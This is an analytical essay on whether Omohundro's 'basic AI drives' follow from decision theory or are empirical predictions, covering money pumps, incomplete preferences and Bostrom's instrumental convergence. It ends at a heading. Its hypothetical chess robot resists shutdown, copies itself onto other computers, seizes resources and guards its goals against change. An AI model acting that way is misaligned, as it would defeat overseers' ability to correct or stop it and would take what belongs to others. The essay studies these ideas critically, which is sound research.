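# Omohundro's Basic AI Drives: Theorem of Decision Theory or Empirical Claim?

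## What Omohundro claimed and what is in dispute

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence will show certain tendencies, the basic AI drives, unless its designers take specific steps against them. He claimed that such a system, whatever its task, will tend to improve itself, guard its goals, protect itself from shutdown and damage, and gather resources. If he is right, a system with a harmless goal could still do harm.

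Omohundro took his tools from the economic theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded in the 1940s. That theory rests on theorems, and his thesis about AI has gained some authority from them. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much of the thesis follows from the mathematics and how much is a prediction about machines and could turn out to be wrong.

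Omohundro first presented the idea in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the long version. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a shorter and more direct paper, followed in November and contains the version that most later writers discuss. It appeared in print in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence.

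### The chess robot and the drives

Omohundro (2008) opens with a chess-playing robot and argues that it will be dangerous unless its builders design it very carefully. The robot's only goal is to play good chess, and its builders gave it no concern for its own survival and no interest in property. Omohundro predicts that it will still resist being unplugged, break into other computers to copy itself onto them, and take resources that belong to other people. In his March 2008 talk on the paper, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he compared the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) goes further: "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." The robot would want a spaceship because most of the matter and energy it could use for chess is in space.

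Self-improvement is the first drive listed in the 2008 paper. A game-playing program that finds a faster search algorithm does the work once and plays better from then on, so changes to its own code are among the most valuable actions open to it. They are also among the riskiest, judged by its current goal, because a mistake that altered that goal would spoil everything it did afterwards. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to build careful models of themselves before changing anything. He thought it hopeless to forbid the changes, because a capable system that gains from rewriting itself will try to get around any barrier in the operating system, and if it cannot change its own code, it might build a second program to do the work.

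Omohundro next described a tendency to make goals explicit. Programmers may leave a system's goal implicit in an algorithm. A system that expects its later versions to modify themselves too has a reason to state the goal explicitly, so that those changes still serve it. If it has several goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers, it also needs a way to trade them off against each other. A utility function provides this by giving each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would at the same time come to act more like the rational agents in economists' models.

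Once the goal is explicit, the system will tend to preserve it. A chess robot that lets someone turn it into a checkers player will play less chess, which is a loss by its current goal. For the same reason, the system will tend to protect whatever measures its success, such as an internal counter of games won. Omohundro allowed for a few systems that would change their own utility functions, but regarded them as oddities.

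The remaining drives are self-protection, resource acquisition and efficiency. A robot can't play chess without power, so it has a drive to protect itself. Almost anything a machine does uses up space, time, matter or free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work), so it also has drives to acquire these four resources and to use them efficiently. In the Summit talk, Omohundro illustrated the rule for efficient use with a body in which the heart and lungs compete for room. If a little more heart would help more than a little more lung, the heart should grow at the lungs' expense until a little more room would help each equally.

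Omohundro groups the drives differently from one text to the next. The long 2007 paper has four (efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity). *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) also has four, but replaces creativity with self-improvement. So the list is best read as a way of sorting the consequences of one line of reasoning, and the number of drives matters little.

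Omohundro defined a "drive" as a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and in the Summit talk he added that a system can have top-level goals that override a drive, at an economic cost to itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the term because it suggests a felt urge that willpower may or may not restrain. He pointed out that most people file their tax returns, but nobody credits them with a drive to do it. The "unless" in Omohundro's definition also makes the thesis hard to test. An AI system that lets its operator shut it down is not a counterexample if its developers trained it to comply, since they may have counteracted the drive. A fair test requires deciding beforehand what counts as counteracting.

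### Goals and expected utility

Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of goal that Omohundro's examples do not separate. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, as the robot values chess. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with a final goal. In Omohundro's story, survival, copies and computing power are instrumental goals. Neither term implies that the agent feels anything.

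Decision theory gives these ideas a precise form. Let *a* be an action and *o* one of the outcomes that might follow from it. Let P(*o* | *a*) be the probability the agent gives to that outcome if it takes the action, and U(*o*) the utility of the outcome. The expected utility of the action is the sum over all possible outcomes:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that chooses the action for which this sum is highest.

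Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and it has time for 100 more games. If it plays on as it is, it will win 60. Alternatively, it can use the time for ten of those games to rewrite its search routine. With probability 0.9 the rewrite works, and the robot wins 80% of the remaining 90 games, which is 72. With probability 0.1 the rewrite introduces a fault, and the robot wins only 30% of them, which is 27. The expected utility of rewriting is 0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 27 = 67.5, more than the 60 from playing on, so a maximiser rewrites its code even though nobody built in a preference for self-improvement.

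If the robot has time for only 20 games and everything else stays the same, playing on yields 12 wins. Rewriting leaves ten games and yields an expected 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 wins, so the maximiser plays on. Its utility function and decision rule are the same as before, and the "drive" has disappeared because there is less time left.

### Theorems and claims about the world

A theorem is true given its premises, so no observation can refute it. For example, the angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. A surveyor who measures a very large triangle on the ground and finds more than 180 has learned that the Earth is not flat, but has not refuted the theorem. An empirical claim is one that observations could refute. The claim that chess programs get stronger with more computing power is empirical, because experiments might have shown otherwise.

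An argument can combine a theorem with empirical claims, as the robot example does. Arithmetic shows that an agent that maximises expected wins and faces exactly those probabilities will rewrite its code. Whether a particular machine is such an agent, and whether rewriting works nine times in ten, are empirical questions. The conclusion that this machine will rewrite its code depends on all three, so it is an empirical claim, even though the arithmetic is certain.

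Omohundro's thesis also combines a theorem with a further claim. In the Summit talk, he reports a theorem that an agent must behave as a rational economic agent if it lacks certain weaknesses that could make it lose resources for nothing. A few sentences later, he describes resources as useful for almost any underlying goal, which is a claim about goals and physics that the theorem does not contain. He does not mark the change, and a listener could easily mistake the whole argument for a proof.

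In his shortest formulation, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reasons that if your goal is to play good chess, and if you play no chess once you are off, then you should try to stay on. The first condition is about the goal, the second is about the world, and the conclusion is about what the agent *should* do. The 2008 paper predicts, without conditions of this kind, that the drives *will* appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". This prediction follows from the 2016 argument only if real systems meet both conditions and do what they should.

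### The argument in four steps

Omohundro does not number his premises. Laid out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI systems, whatever their original design, come to maximise expected utility.
2. An expected-utility maximiser with a given goal, such as winning at chess, gains from surviving, from keeping that goal and from having more resources.
3. What holds for chess holds for most goals.
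4. The systems that people actually build will have goals of this kind and will act on them.

Omohundro uses the theorem to support his claim that AI systems come to maximise expected utility. He argues that an agent that does not do so can give up resources for nothing, and that a system able to inspect itself will find and fix such vulnerabilities. He meant this to hold for neural networks, theorem-provers and evolved programs alike. But the theorem concerns agents without these vulnerabilities. The claim that a machine will look for them, recognise them and be able to repair them is a forecast about self-modifying software, and Omohundro himself added that the repair must not take too many resources. Critics also question whether an agent has to maximise expected utility to avoid such losses.

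The claim that survival and resources benefit an agent that already maximises and has a suitable goal is the part of Omohundro's argument closest to pure deduction. Even this claim depends on facts about the situation, as in the example of the robot with 20 games left. Protecting itself or gaining resources must serve the agent's goal better than the alternatives, once the action's downsides are counted.

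The phrase "most goals" is hard to define. In the Summit talk, Omohundro lists money-seeking, peace-seeking, happiness-seeking, chess-playing and theorem-proving agents, and says the drives follow if more resources would help the agent achieve its goals. That condition makes the claim about acquiring resources close to a tautology, since an agent that would do better with more resources has, other things equal, a reason to get them. Without the condition, Omohundro needs a claim about how common such goals are, and "common" has no meaning until somebody decides which goals to count and how to weight them. One could count the projects that people find natural, or weight every mathematically possible utility function equally, and there is no reason to expect the same answer from both methods.

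Even a proof about most possible goals would not show which goals real systems have. Developers do not choose goals at random, and a trained or programmed system may have nothing worth calling a goal about the wider world. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University project's blog, applies this point to the chess example. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. Disabling a power switch is not a position on the board, so for such a program it is neither a good move nor a bad one, and more computing power would not change that.

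This is correct about an ordinary chess engine, which searches only through legal positions. It does not affect the deduction about Omohundro's robot, because he defines an intelligent system as one that takes actions *in the world* to accomplish its goal, and a chess engine in the Utrecht sense falls outside that definition. The objection does show how much the deduction depends on the definition. A reader who pictures a familiar chess program and grants that it "wants to win" has already conceded that its goal extends beyond the board. The blog post raises the obvious reply, an algorithm with a wider search space. The argument then depends on which particular systems choose among actions in the world by their consequences, and over how long a period.

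### Bostrom's restatement

In 2012 Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the idea instrumental convergence, the term most people now use. He credits Omohundro with two pioneering papers and says the underlying idea is the same. Bostrom's thesis is that achieving any of several instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources.

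Bostrom's claim is more careful than Omohundro's. It covers "many intelligent agents" rather than "any design", and the result depends on the situation as well as the goal. (The sentence that introduces the thesis is bolder, referring to "almost any" agent and "almost any" final goal.) Bostrom also does not rely on the claim that AI systems turn into expected-utility maximisers. He assumes only intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he reasons that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice the instrumental reasons it has.

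The range of final goals comes from a companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Bostrom notes that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. Because the thesis concerns logical possibility, it also gives no basis for predicting which goals developers will produce. His version therefore has the same two weaknesses as Omohundro's, since it leaves unclear how to count goals and how to draw conclusions about actual agents from possible ones.

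He acknowledges opposing reasons more openly than Omohundro does. An agent can have an instrumental reason to become more intelligent but a stronger reason not to, for instance if it can consult reliable experts or if the effort of thinking outweighs the benefit. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

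## Does avoiding exploitation require maximising expected utility?

Omohundro bases his claim that AI systems will come to maximise expected utility on a result about pointless losses, which in his talks he credits to von Neumann and Morgenstern and the economists who extended their work. But the theorem von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 links expected utility to four conditions on an agent's preferences and does not involve losses. Showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid pointless losses takes a further argument, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a good one.

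### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem is about choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of winning a chess game and a 30% chance of losing it. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. It strictly prefers X if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, and it is indifferent if the weak preference holds both ways. The expression *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. The four conditions, or axioms, are these:

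- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y, or Y to X, or both.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B for sure, and some other gamble between A and C is worse. (Both gambles must give A and C probabilities above zero.)
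- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, whatever Z is and whatever the value of *p* between 0 and 1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them. "Represents" means that the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's.

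A chess robot that prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss illustrates where the utility numbers come from. We can assign the win a utility of 1 and the loss a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that there is some chance of winning at which the robot is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble on a win or a loss. If that chance is 0.4, the draw has a utility of 0.4.

Now take a lottery with a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss. By independence, replacing the draw with its equivalent gamble doesn't change how the robot ranks the lottery. This leaves a gamble between a win and a loss, with a 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62 probability of winning. Every lottery over these outcomes reduces in this way to a single chance of winning, which is its expected utility, and the robot prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

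So the utilities summarise preferences that the robot already has, and it need not store the number 0.4 or multiply anything. The theorem also doesn't show that any actual machine satisfies the axioms. But because it is an "if and only if" result, an agent that breaks any of them has preferences that no utility function can represent in this way.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as on a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage in 1954, and Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, extended the theory to cases such as horse races, where each agent has to form its own probabilities. Their results also show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility.

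### Money pumps and Dutch books

In the Summit talk, Omohundro conceded that it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history will obey a particular list of axioms. He thought it much more convincing to show what a system loses by breaking them, so he recast the theory in terms of vulnerabilities to pointless loss. *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) even calls vulnerability to such losses the "basic content" of the expected utility theorem.

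Omohundro's simplest case, from the 2008 talk, is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it starts in Memphis with $300, and cares enough about each move to pay the $10 it costs. It pays $10 to go to Chicago, $10 more to go to New York, and another $10 to return to Memphis, leaving it with $270. After nine more rounds, it has no money left. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. No swindler is needed, since in Omohundro's version the agent just wastes time and energy driving in circles.

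No utility function fits these preferences. Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis, so Memphis would need a higher number than itself. But the agent loses the $300 only if someone keeps offering the trades, its preferences stay the same, and it judges each trade without regard to the others. Philosophers have designed money pumps for agents that know the whole series of trades in advance, but these depend on assumptions about how such agents plan.

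For choices under uncertainty, Omohundro used what he called Dutch bets, which philosophers usually call a Dutch book. Suppose an agent thinks each horse in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning. It will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for a total of $1.20 and pays out $1 whichever horse wins. The agent is certain to lose 20 cents because its probabilities add up to more than 1. This is a good reason for an agent's beliefs to obey the laws of probability, but it doesn't constrain the agent's preferences.

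Even a conclusive argument against circular preferences and inconsistent beliefs would give Omohundro only part of what he needs, because an agent must satisfy all four axioms to count as a maximiser. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales looked for an exploitation argument for each axiom. Drawing on Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he found candidate arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but none for continuity.

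Suppose an agent won't accept any risk of a catastrophe, however small, for the sake of an ordinary benefit. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and the same to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.01%, or anything above zero. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny each time, so it suffers no guaranteed loss, even if its choices may look foolish. Bales thinks that a capable AI system might well behave like this, for instance if it gave infinite weight to preventing the suffering of infinitely many people. A fraudster couldn't easily exploit such a system by promising it infinite value for £100, because it would have to consider whether the fraudster was lying and whether the £100 could do more for the same cause elsewhere.

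One could drop the continuity axiom. Mathematicians have models of choice without it, and some without completeness as well. But a model with fewer axioms allows more kinds of behaviour, so it is less useful for predicting what an AI system will do.

### Incomplete preferences

The longest argument has been about completeness. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued against a claim that AI safety researchers had been repeating for about fifteen years. The claim is that certain theorems show that an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximiser or else be liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.

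The best-known defence of the idea is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an Arbital article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He begins by asking why an AI system would care that expected utility is popular with academics. He answers that any agent that avoids plainly self-defeating choices will look like an expected-utility maximiser, and that many theorems point to this conclusion.

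Thornley examined the theorems that writers usually cite to show that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility, and argued that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments are, but they concern only beliefs. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, comes closest because it shows that undominated policies are the ones that maximise expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

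Thornley traced the claim to the appendix of Omohundro's long 2007 paper, which tries to derive the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. He found two gaps in the derivation. Omohundro overlooks completeness, so he treats the absence of circular preferences as if it put all the options into a single order. He also overlooks continuity. For lotteries, he simplifies an argument that the economist Jerry Green published in 1987, but Green had assumed continuity and every other axiom except independence.

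An agent can lack a strict preference between two things without being indifferent between them. An agent offered two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either pot makes it prefer that pot. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can describe it. If the egg and the album had equal utilities, the agent would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, and if their utilities were unequal, it would prefer one of them even without the extra dollar.

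An agent with this gap can be money-pumped, but nothing in its preferences makes it accept the trades. Say the agent owns the egg and swaps it for the album, which it may do because it doesn't prefer the egg. Somebody then offers to take the album and give back the egg for a fee of one dollar. The agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so it may accept this trade too and end up with its own egg and a dollar less. It could just as well refuse, unlike the traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago, who wants to make each move.

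Thornley therefore proposes that such an agent follow the rule of never choosing an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg for the album, the agent refuses to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. It avoids the loss without going against any preference, yet it still doesn't maximise expected utility. Thornley argues that the rule defeats every money pump aimed at completeness. He also proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

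John Wentworth, another writer on AI alignment, had suggested that agents with gaps in their preferences should trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they have. An agent that follows this rule also avoids losing the dollar. But if someone offers it the album for the egg, and would then offer it the egg plus a dollar for the album, it refuses the first trade and misses a free dollar.

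Gustafsson objected that once the agent has the album, the egg is gone and should not affect what it does next. Its remaining options are the album and the egg minus a dollar, and it prefers neither to the other, so it has no reason to rule one out. Gustafsson also noted that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, because an agent with complete preferences avoids them too. Thornley answered that Gustafsson is concerned with what rationality requires, while the argument about AI depends on predicting what advanced systems will do. It is easy to imagine a system whose choices depend partly on what it has already turned down. Thornley has the stronger argument about what the theorems establish, because the principle that agents must ignore options they have passed up is a premise that needs a defence. But his answer doesn't show that AI systems will have gaps in their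 preferences.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought that Thornley had defined his target too narrowly. He proved a small theorem about an agent that can state, for any two possible worlds, what it would pay to move from one to the other. If no round trip ever loses the agent money, its preferences can't run in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cycles, which is well short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah himself had pointed out that the setup may assume completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. By the end they agreed on the mathematics but still differed over whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had merely left out a premise, as people often do when they put a theorem into plain English.

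Other participants in the discussion thought completeness was a reasonable assumption and asked for one example of a powerful, useful system without it. Thornley replied that he was working on one. Some disagreed, arguing that every real agent has gaps in its preferences because comparing options takes computation. Closing all the gaps could take far too long, and closing them arbitrarily might create the preference cycles that money pumps exploit.

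Another reply is that Thornley's logic is sound but may make little difference to behaviour. Once the agent has turned down the egg, it acts as though it preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar, and each later refusal settles another comparison. To an outside observer, it gradually comes to look as though its preferences are complete. Thornley agreed, but only for an agent that has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. Bales, who is interested in predicting a system's behaviour and not in how it reaches its decisions, suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds for his purpose, though he doesn't argue the point in detail.

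### Rationality as an attractor

Even if Thornley is wrong and every agent that fails to maximise expected utility is open to exploitation, Omohundro would still have to show that AI systems will act to remove this vulnerability. He thinks self-improving systems of all kinds will converge on rational agency.

Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would look for vulnerabilities that nobody had exploited yet and remove as many as it could. Evolution does not look ahead in this way. When Omohundro was young, a male bird mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew at it for hours. It came back every day for a month. Birds had not evolved among bumpers, so natural selection had never had the chance to remove this weakness. Markets have the same limitation, because competitors punish only the mistakes that they have learned to exploit.

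The argument requires rational agents to stay as they are and other systems to become more like them. The mathematics helps support the first claim. If an agent has a fixed utility function and consistent probabilities, no series of trades it accepts can bring it back to where it started but worse off, so it has no flaw of that kind to repair. The second claim is still a prediction, and even a system that can find and repair a vulnerability will do so only if it judges the repair worthwhile.

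A system with circular preferences has no obvious standard for deciding whether to change them. In the Stanford talk, Omohundro treats the choice between thinking further and acting as an economic decision. At some point acting has the higher expected utility, and the system stops thinking. That is a good answer for a system that already has a utility function. A system with circular preferences doesn't have one, and it can break the circle only by giving up a preference it now holds.

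Bales shows why this can be a real cost. Applied to the three cities, his argument runs as follows. A system with the circular preferences builds a successor without them, and does so by making the successor prefer Memphis to Chicago. The successor, finding itself in Chicago, will pay $10 to get to Memphis. But the original system prefers Chicago, so by its lights the successor has paid to make matters worse. (Bales assumes that the original system cares about what happens regardless of which system brings it about.)

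In *AI prediction case study 5*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept Omohundro's version of the theorem, on which an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is exploitable, but they deny that this would drive an AI system to become a maximiser. A maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. A system that tried to turn its present, less orderly values into such a function might leave something out and lose it for good, and the damage would grow as the system kept improving itself. A system that understands itself poorly could reasonably decide that the change is too dangerous. Omohundro's own claim that AI systems will guard their goals strengthens this objection, because a system that guards its goals has a reason to leave its values in their present form.

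A second objection is that exact maximisation takes too much computation. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty moments faces 10²⁰ possible sequences, even before it considers how the world might respond. Omohundro accepts that real systems can only approximate the ideal, and Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that such systems can gain only part of the benefit of becoming rational. Some researchers argue that the same problem affects a system that behaves *as if* it maximised, since its dispositions would have to contain the answers to the same intractable problem. Bales doesn't regard this as decisive, because a system can still approximate maximisation by using a coarser picture of the world or shortcuts that come close.

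The other two objections concern the threat itself. Armstrong and colleagues observe that people fall for extended warranties and marketing tricks but don't usually lose money repeatedly to the same blatant scheme. An AI system that could keep its losses equally small would be under little pressure to reform. A maximiser would not accept even small avoidable losses, but a system that isn't yet a maximiser has no reason to apply that standard. Social pressure might also discourage reform, since agents in a stable group could agree to forgo full rationality for the sake of cohesion. Armstrong and colleagues say only that many such situations are plausible, and they grant that the case for becoming rational is strongest where competition is fierce.

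Bales gives further reasons to think the benefits are modest. To run a money pump on an AI system, an exploiter has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to supply the goods. If the weakness concerns a rare mineral, only someone with access to that mineral can use it. Consistent preferences also don't protect a system from lies, threats or someone with a better knowledge of the stock market, which are the usual ways people exploit one another. An exploiter who couldn't run a money pump could try one of these instead. Developers might therefore do more good by teaching a system about finance than by making its preferences consistent. These points don't apply to the bird and the bumper, where the loss occurred without any exploiter. Bales allows for such cases but thinks they justify only a limited immunity.

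He also doubts that AI systems will rewrite themselves to escape exploitation, and bases the case for rationality on how people develop AI. Developers work to make systems more capable, drop the weaker ones and use AI to help build the next generation. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these practices should make systems harder to exploit.

Bales thinks that this pressure is real but may not lead agents all the way to maximising expected utility. Company boards face intense competition, and many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member has any. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Boards go on voting anyway, so either the weakness does them little harm or voting has advantages that make up for it. Greater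 intelligence may not bring agents closer to satisfying the axioms either. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans do, perhaps because a richer view of the world leads to more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. He presents both points as only suggestive.

He concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He thinks one can defend the weaker claim that pressure to be competent will push advanced AI systems towards behaving more like expected-utility maximisers, mostly in situations they often meet and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. That may be enough for Omohundro's purposes, since a system doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser to have a use for electricity or spare computers. But it leaves open what the system's utility function contains. Any behaviour maximises some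 utility function, so nothing follows about survival or resources until the range of possible goals is narrowed.

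## What expected-utility maximisation rules out when the goal is unknown

Even if the doubts about exploitation are mistaken and advanced AI systems will behave, in Bales's phrase, "as if maximising expected utility", von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not specify what counts as an outcome or which outcomes the agent prefers.

Rohin Shah has argued that with those two matters left open, the theorem gives no reason to expect any particular behaviour, dangerous or otherwise. Katja Grace (2021) sets out his argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* in order to dispute it. Shah's argument starts from the observation, made by others before him, that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

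### A utility function for any behaviour

The proof takes a few lines. A history is a complete record of what an agent observes and does. A policy, written π, is a rule that fixes what the agent does next, given everything that has happened so far. Pick any policy, however silly, and define a utility function over histories:

U(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

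An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever happens, because the function depends only on whether the agent's actions match π. For any other policy, the expected utility equals the probability that the agent never departs from π, which is at most 1. So π maximises expected utility.

A robot that presses its own off switch whenever it finds itself on can be an expected-utility maximiser, even though it does the opposite of protecting itself. This is the case if its utility is 1 when it presses the switch at every opportunity and 0 otherwise. A spare battery or a backup copy can't raise its utility above 1, and delaying the press to get either would reduce it to 0.

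Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Suppose its motors follow a long list of random numbers, and its utility is 1 as long as every twitch matches the list. If somebody cuts the power, the robot has made no wrong twitch, so its utility is still 1 and it had no reason to stop them. The robot doesn't need to calculate a utility. Grace adds that one could equally describe it as wanting exactly the events that occur, or as indifferent between all outcomes, which would make every policy equally good.

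The same freedom means that the traveller who pays to go round in circles between Memphis, Chicago and New York can still be maximising expected utility. No utility function over *cities* fits that behaviour, but one over histories does, because being in Memphis after a round trip is a different history from never having left. The traveller may simply have wanted the trip. In Grace's version, someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, but the airline has not money-pumped them.

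An observer who knows only that a system maximises expected utility can't rule out anything it might do, so none of Omohundro's drives follows from maximisation alone. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because of what its utility function contains, and a robot with a different utility function could maximise expected utility by switching itself off.

Whether a maximiser lets itself be switched off can depend on the details of its utility function. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch once a minute, press its off switch at noon, and go on twitching if it is still on after that. Under the utility function above, it switches itself off at noon. Suppose instead that the robot earns one point for *each* action that matches the policy. Pressing the switch at noon earns a point, but then the robot can earn no more. If it doesn't press the switch, it misses the noon point but earns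 one at 12:01 and another at 12:02, which puts it ahead, so a maximiser stays on. Both functions reward the robot for following the same policy, but under the second it can earn more by staying on longer.

### Restrictions that bring the drives back

One remedy is to require that utility depend on outcomes and not on whole histories, where an outcome is a snapshot of the world at some moment, with no record of how it came about. The construction then fails, because a snapshot doesn't show whether the robot made the prescribed twitches. If twitching drains a battery and the robot's utility rises with the remaining charge, twitching for no purpose is a mistake.

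The restriction to snapshots works only if they are coarse, because a sufficiently detailed one includes memories, logs and worn motor parts, from which one could work out much of the history. But coarse snapshots leave out things that people care about, such as whether someone won a game by cheating. They also don't suit Omohundro's robot very well, because its utility is the number of games it wins over its lifetime, which is a fact about a history. The snapshot could include a counter showing the total, but then the robot would do best to change the counter. Omohundro needs a restriction that the theorem doesn't supply: the utility function may range over time, but it must depend on what happens in the world and not on whether the robot's actions match a list.

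Another remedy is to require that the goal be simple, which excludes most of the utility functions that the construction produces. The function for the random twitches, for example, is as long as the list of twitches, and no engineer would write it down. But some of the functions are simple. Always choosing the option labelled "A", another example from Shah's side of the argument, maximises a utility function that can be stated in one line.

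For self-protection, the important restriction is that the agent must have more to gain by acting later. Five robots show how the three restrictions come apart:

| What the robot maximises | Is it about results in the world? | Is it simple to state? | Can acting later add to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if its twitches all match a long random list, otherwise 0 | No | No | No |
| 1 if it always picks option "A", otherwise 0 | No | Yes | No |
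| 1 if it is off at midnight, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | No, if it will stay off |
| The number of twitches it makes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The number of chess games it wins | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the robots in the last two rows have a standing reason to keep themselves running. The robot that counts its twitches needs a power supply as much as the chess robot does, although its goal is pointless and concerns only its own movements. For a while, it might look exactly like the robot that twitches from a list. The robot that is to be off at midnight has a simple goal about the state of the world and, in ordinary circumstances, no reason to survive. But if somebody might switch it back on at eleven, it has a reason to stay on until it has prevented that.

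### Omohundro's "perverse" goals

Omohundro knew that some goals don't produce the drives. In his 2016 post, he claims that the logic of the chess robot applies to "almost any simple goal". He sets aside what he calls perverse goals, such as turning yourself off, because they "aren't relevant for most real systems". In the 2008 talk, he describes a system whose utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function equals zero. This system does best by rewriting that stored function. Omohundro dismisses it as "probably not the sort of system we want to design".

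These exclusions are the kind of restriction that the argument needs, and they don't come from the mathematics. They don't come from simplicity either, since turning yourself off is at least as simple a goal as playing good chess. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* has the same difficulty. It lists the goals of using as few resources as possible and of being as unintelligent as possible under "pathological cases", and calls them relatively specific. But using as few resources as possible is no more specific than winning as many chess games as possible. (The wiki also mentions an exception that needs no odd goal. If two AI systems have the same goal, the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control.)

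Omohundro sets aside perverse goals, such as self-destruction or wasting resources, because he expects systems with them to be rare. Evolution shapes organisms to survive and reproduce, and engineers build machines for particular purposes. This argument is persuasive for extreme cases, since hardly anyone would buy a robot whose only goal is to be switched off. But it is a claim about what evolution and engineers produce, and it could be true of nearly every product on sale without following from any axiom about preferences.

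Omohundro's exception for perverse goals also covers less than he needs. Many useful machines have a purpose that ends, or that consists in stopping. A circuit breaker exists to cut the current, and Omohundro himself has proposed building AI systems that turn themselves off if anything is not as expected. Shutdown is a fallback in that proposal, not the system's whole goal, but it shows that engineers have reasons to make switching off desirable. He also offers no test for perversity that is independent of the drives. If a perverse goal just means one that doesn't give rise to the drives, then it is trivially true that every other goal does.

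### Goal-directedness as a separate premise

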